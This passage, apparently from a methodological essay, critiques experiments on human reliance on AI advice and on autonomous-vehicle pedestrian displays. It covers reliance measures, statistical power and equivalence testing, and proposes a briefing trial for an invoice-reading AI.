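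Two newer measures avoid this. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), an experiment on AI training, used both:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

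A person who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Both scores are high only if the person can tell good advice from bad. Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start do not count, because they do not show whether the person relied on the AI.

Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used relative AI reliance, and nine used relative self-reliance. Both measures require participants to answer alone before they see the advice. This is a limitation because, in everyday use, people often see an AI's answer before forming their own, and may examine it less carefully.

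### A non-significant difference is not equality

The first paper on the Toyota Stadium experiment treated a non-significant difference in trust as equality. Liu and Hirayama do the same for all six of their ratings, concluding that people's feelings about the driverless car had improved to match those about the human-driven one. They calculated that they needed at least 26 participants for an 85% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference among their four conditions. That calculation was sensible for finding differences, but it does not justify concluding that two conditions are the same.

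To show that two conditions are practically equal, researchers should first decide how large a difference would matter, then get a result precise enough to rule out anything larger. In the car-park experiment, the remaining gap in trust was 0.18 standard deviations. If each person's ratings of the two cars had a correlation of 0.5, the 90% confidence interval would run from about −0.12 to 0.48, so the data would be compatible with both no gap and a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. Even if there were no gap, the experiment would have needed about 215 people instead of 32 to have an 80% chance of ruling out gaps larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

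Tran and colleagues make a similar mistake when they infer from a non-significant result that the briefing had a "uniform" effect across the displays. Their averages suggested that briefed people saw the linked displays somewhat more favourably than the other conditions.

### Systems that are always right

An experiment can detect over-reliance only if it includes trials in which the system is wrong. Without them, anything that makes people follow the system more, including a misleading briefing, will look like an improvement.

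*A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) examined 31 studies published between 2010 and 2020. In five of them (16%), the car slowed down in every trial. The review cites a warning from Deb and others that participants in such studies may expect the car always to stop, and so step onto the road immediately.

In 22 of the studies, the car sometimes yielded and sometimes drove on. This is better because participants have to pay attention, but it tests a false signal only if the display contradicts what the car does. The review also found no study in which several pedestrians interacted with one vehicle, so these studies could not show whether people in a group can tell who a signal is for.

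Researchers have started to look for such problems. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) used eye tracking in virtual reality to study how external displays interfere with pedestrians' behaviour on multi-lane streets.

### How many people would an experiment need?

Many of the pedestrian and driver experiments were too small to detect a realistic effect of a briefing. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. With 16 people in each group and one score per person, an experiment has that chance only if the effect is at least about one standard deviation. An effect that large would put the average briefed person above about 84% of the unbriefed people.

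The table shows how many people a comparison of two separate groups would need, using two of the briefing's effects at Toyota Stadium as examples.

| True effect, in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 |
| 0.60, as for ease of prediction | 45 |
| 0.23, as for trust | About 300 |

With 16 people per group, a study would have less than a 40% chance of detecting an effect of 0.60. Measuring the same people repeatedly can improve that chance, but it does not make up for having very few people.

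Dangerous mistakes are harder to study, because each person either makes the mistake or does not. Suppose that 35% of people follow a false yielding light, as in the Leeds simulator, and that a better briefing would halve this to 17.5%. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 comes from the 80% power and 5% risk. With rates of 0.35 and 0.175, the formula gives about 95, and a slightly more exact one gives 98. If Kaleefathullah and colleagues had divided their 53 remaining participants between two briefings, they would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the improvement.

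Experiments on AI advice tend to be larger. The 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had an average of 309 participants, although the number varied widely. Dividing 309 people into four equal groups would put about 77 in each, enough to detect an effect of about 0.45. But 20 of the 22 experiments used members of the public or online workers instead of specialists, and seven used a simulated AI. These experiments can measure an effect more precisely, but their results may apply less well to people using AI in their own jobs.

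### A trial for an AI display

Suppose that an AI system reads scanned invoices and fills in the amount to pay. It puts a green label on amounts it rates as likely to be right and an amber label on doubtful ones. An accounts clerk can approve an amount immediately or spend half a minute opening the original invoice. Researchers could randomly assign clerks to one of four groups:

- **No briefing.** They see the labels without an explanation.
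- **Meaning only.** They read what green and amber mean.
- **Meaning and error rate.** They also read how often each label is wrong.
- **Meaning and practice on failures.** They read what the labels mean, then process 20 invoices with feedback, including several with a green label and a wrong amount.

The other groups would spend the same time entering amounts by hand, because practising with an AI that was always right might make them trust it more. Everyone would learn in the general instructions that they could open the original invoice.

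The group that hears about the error rate might read this briefing:

> This system reads each supplier's invoice and fills in the amount to pay. A green label means the system rated the amount as likely to be right, and an amber label means it rated the amount as doubtful. Neither label means that a person has checked the amount. The labels are sometimes wrong. In tests, 8 out of 10 amounts with a green label were right and 2 were wrong. With an amber label, 4 out of 10 were right and 6 were wrong. You can open the original invoice at any time and compare the amounts yourself.

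The group that learns only the meaning would read just the first paragraph.

Each clerk would then process two sets of 40 invoices without feedback. In each set, 30 invoices would have green labels, 24 of them with correct amounts, and 10 would have amber labels, four of them with correct amounts. Clerks would estimate the probability that each amount was correct in one set, and either approve or open each invoice in the other. The tasks should be separate because someone who has just estimated a probability may be more careful than usual. Half of the clerks would start with each task.

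The researchers would grade the predictions by Brier score, where lower is better. A clerk who took the labels literally, predicting 100% for green and 0% for amber, would score 0.25. One who used the error rates from the briefing would score 0.18. To do better, a clerk would need another cue, so the researchers could have the AI make most of its mistakes on invoices with visible handwritten changes. The written briefings would not mention this, but clerks who practised on failures might notice it. If those clerks did best, a further trial could test whether adding a sentence about handwriting to the briefing would work as well as the practice.

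For reliance, the researchers would separately count how many right and wrong amounts clerks approved without opening the invoice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) similarly used separate rates for over-reliance and under-reliance, with one AI whose confidence was calibrated and another that was overconfident. The results would then help to distinguish between possible effects of a briefing:

| Effect of the briefing | Right amounts approved unopened | Wrong amounts approved unopened |
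|---|---|---|
| Makes people trust the system more | More | More |
| Makes people generally warier | Fewer | Fewer |
| Helps people tell right from wrong | The same or more | Fewer |

Four weeks later, the clerks would return and repeat both tasks without a reminder. Half of each group would use the same version as before, which would show how much they had forgotten. The other half would use an updated version in which 12 of the 30 green labels were on wrong amounts, mostly on invoices in foreign currencies. Comparing the two halves would show whether an outdated briefing, or practice on a fault that no longer exists, leaves people worse off than no briefing.

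The number of clerks needed depends on what share of unbriefed people approve the first wrong amount with a green label. If 35% do and a briefing halves that share, each group needs about 131 people, allowing for three comparisons with the unbriefed group. That makes 524 in total, or about 700 if a quarter do not return. If 70% do and a briefing halves that, about 42 per group would be enough, so a small pilot should come first to estimate the share. Groups would be smaller at the retest, but each clerk would see several wrong labels, which partly makes up for this.

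### In defence of the existing work

Much of this research was exploratory because designers first had to find out which colours, words and symbols people could understand, and ratings are an easy way to discard the unclear ones. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (Rouchitsas and Alm, 2019) reports that people benefited from external displays in the great majority of studies, but that the field lacked standard evaluation procedures. BSI's *PD ISO/TR 23720 Road Vehicles* concerns an international technical report on methods for evaluating such displays.

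Safety is an even better reason for this omission, because to stage a false yielding light on a real road, researchers would have to drive towards someone who believed the car was going to stop. Liu and Hirayama limited their car to 8 km/h and kept an expert driver at the wheel. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes an earlier study in which the pedestrian never crossed in front of the vehicle. Virtual reality removes the danger, but according to Tran and colleagues' review of virtual-reality studies, participants overestimate vehicle speeds and take more risks when they can't be hurt.

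Clear signals also have some value even if they do not improve anyone's predictions. After the briefing, participants at Toyota Stadium felt more relief while crossing, and the car was in fact going to wait for them. It is unpleasant to stand in front of an empty car and wonder what it will do, and an accurate explanation can end that uncertainty.

These arguments justify keeping false signals off public roads, but they don't justify omitting the other tests. *Analyzing the behaviors of pedestrians and cyclists*, a review of controlled experiments, recommends collecting more varied data on behaviour. Researchers could also collect predictions safely. They could pause a video or blank a headset as the car approaches, ask participants how likely the car is to stop, and compare their answers with what it does. Including an unbriefed group in a simulator study would add no danger either.

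The safety argument hardly applies to most AI displays, and researchers already routinely show people wrong AI answers. They could also ask those people to predict which answers are right and invite them back a month later. The main obstacles are the cost of recruiting enough people and the difficulty of getting them to return.
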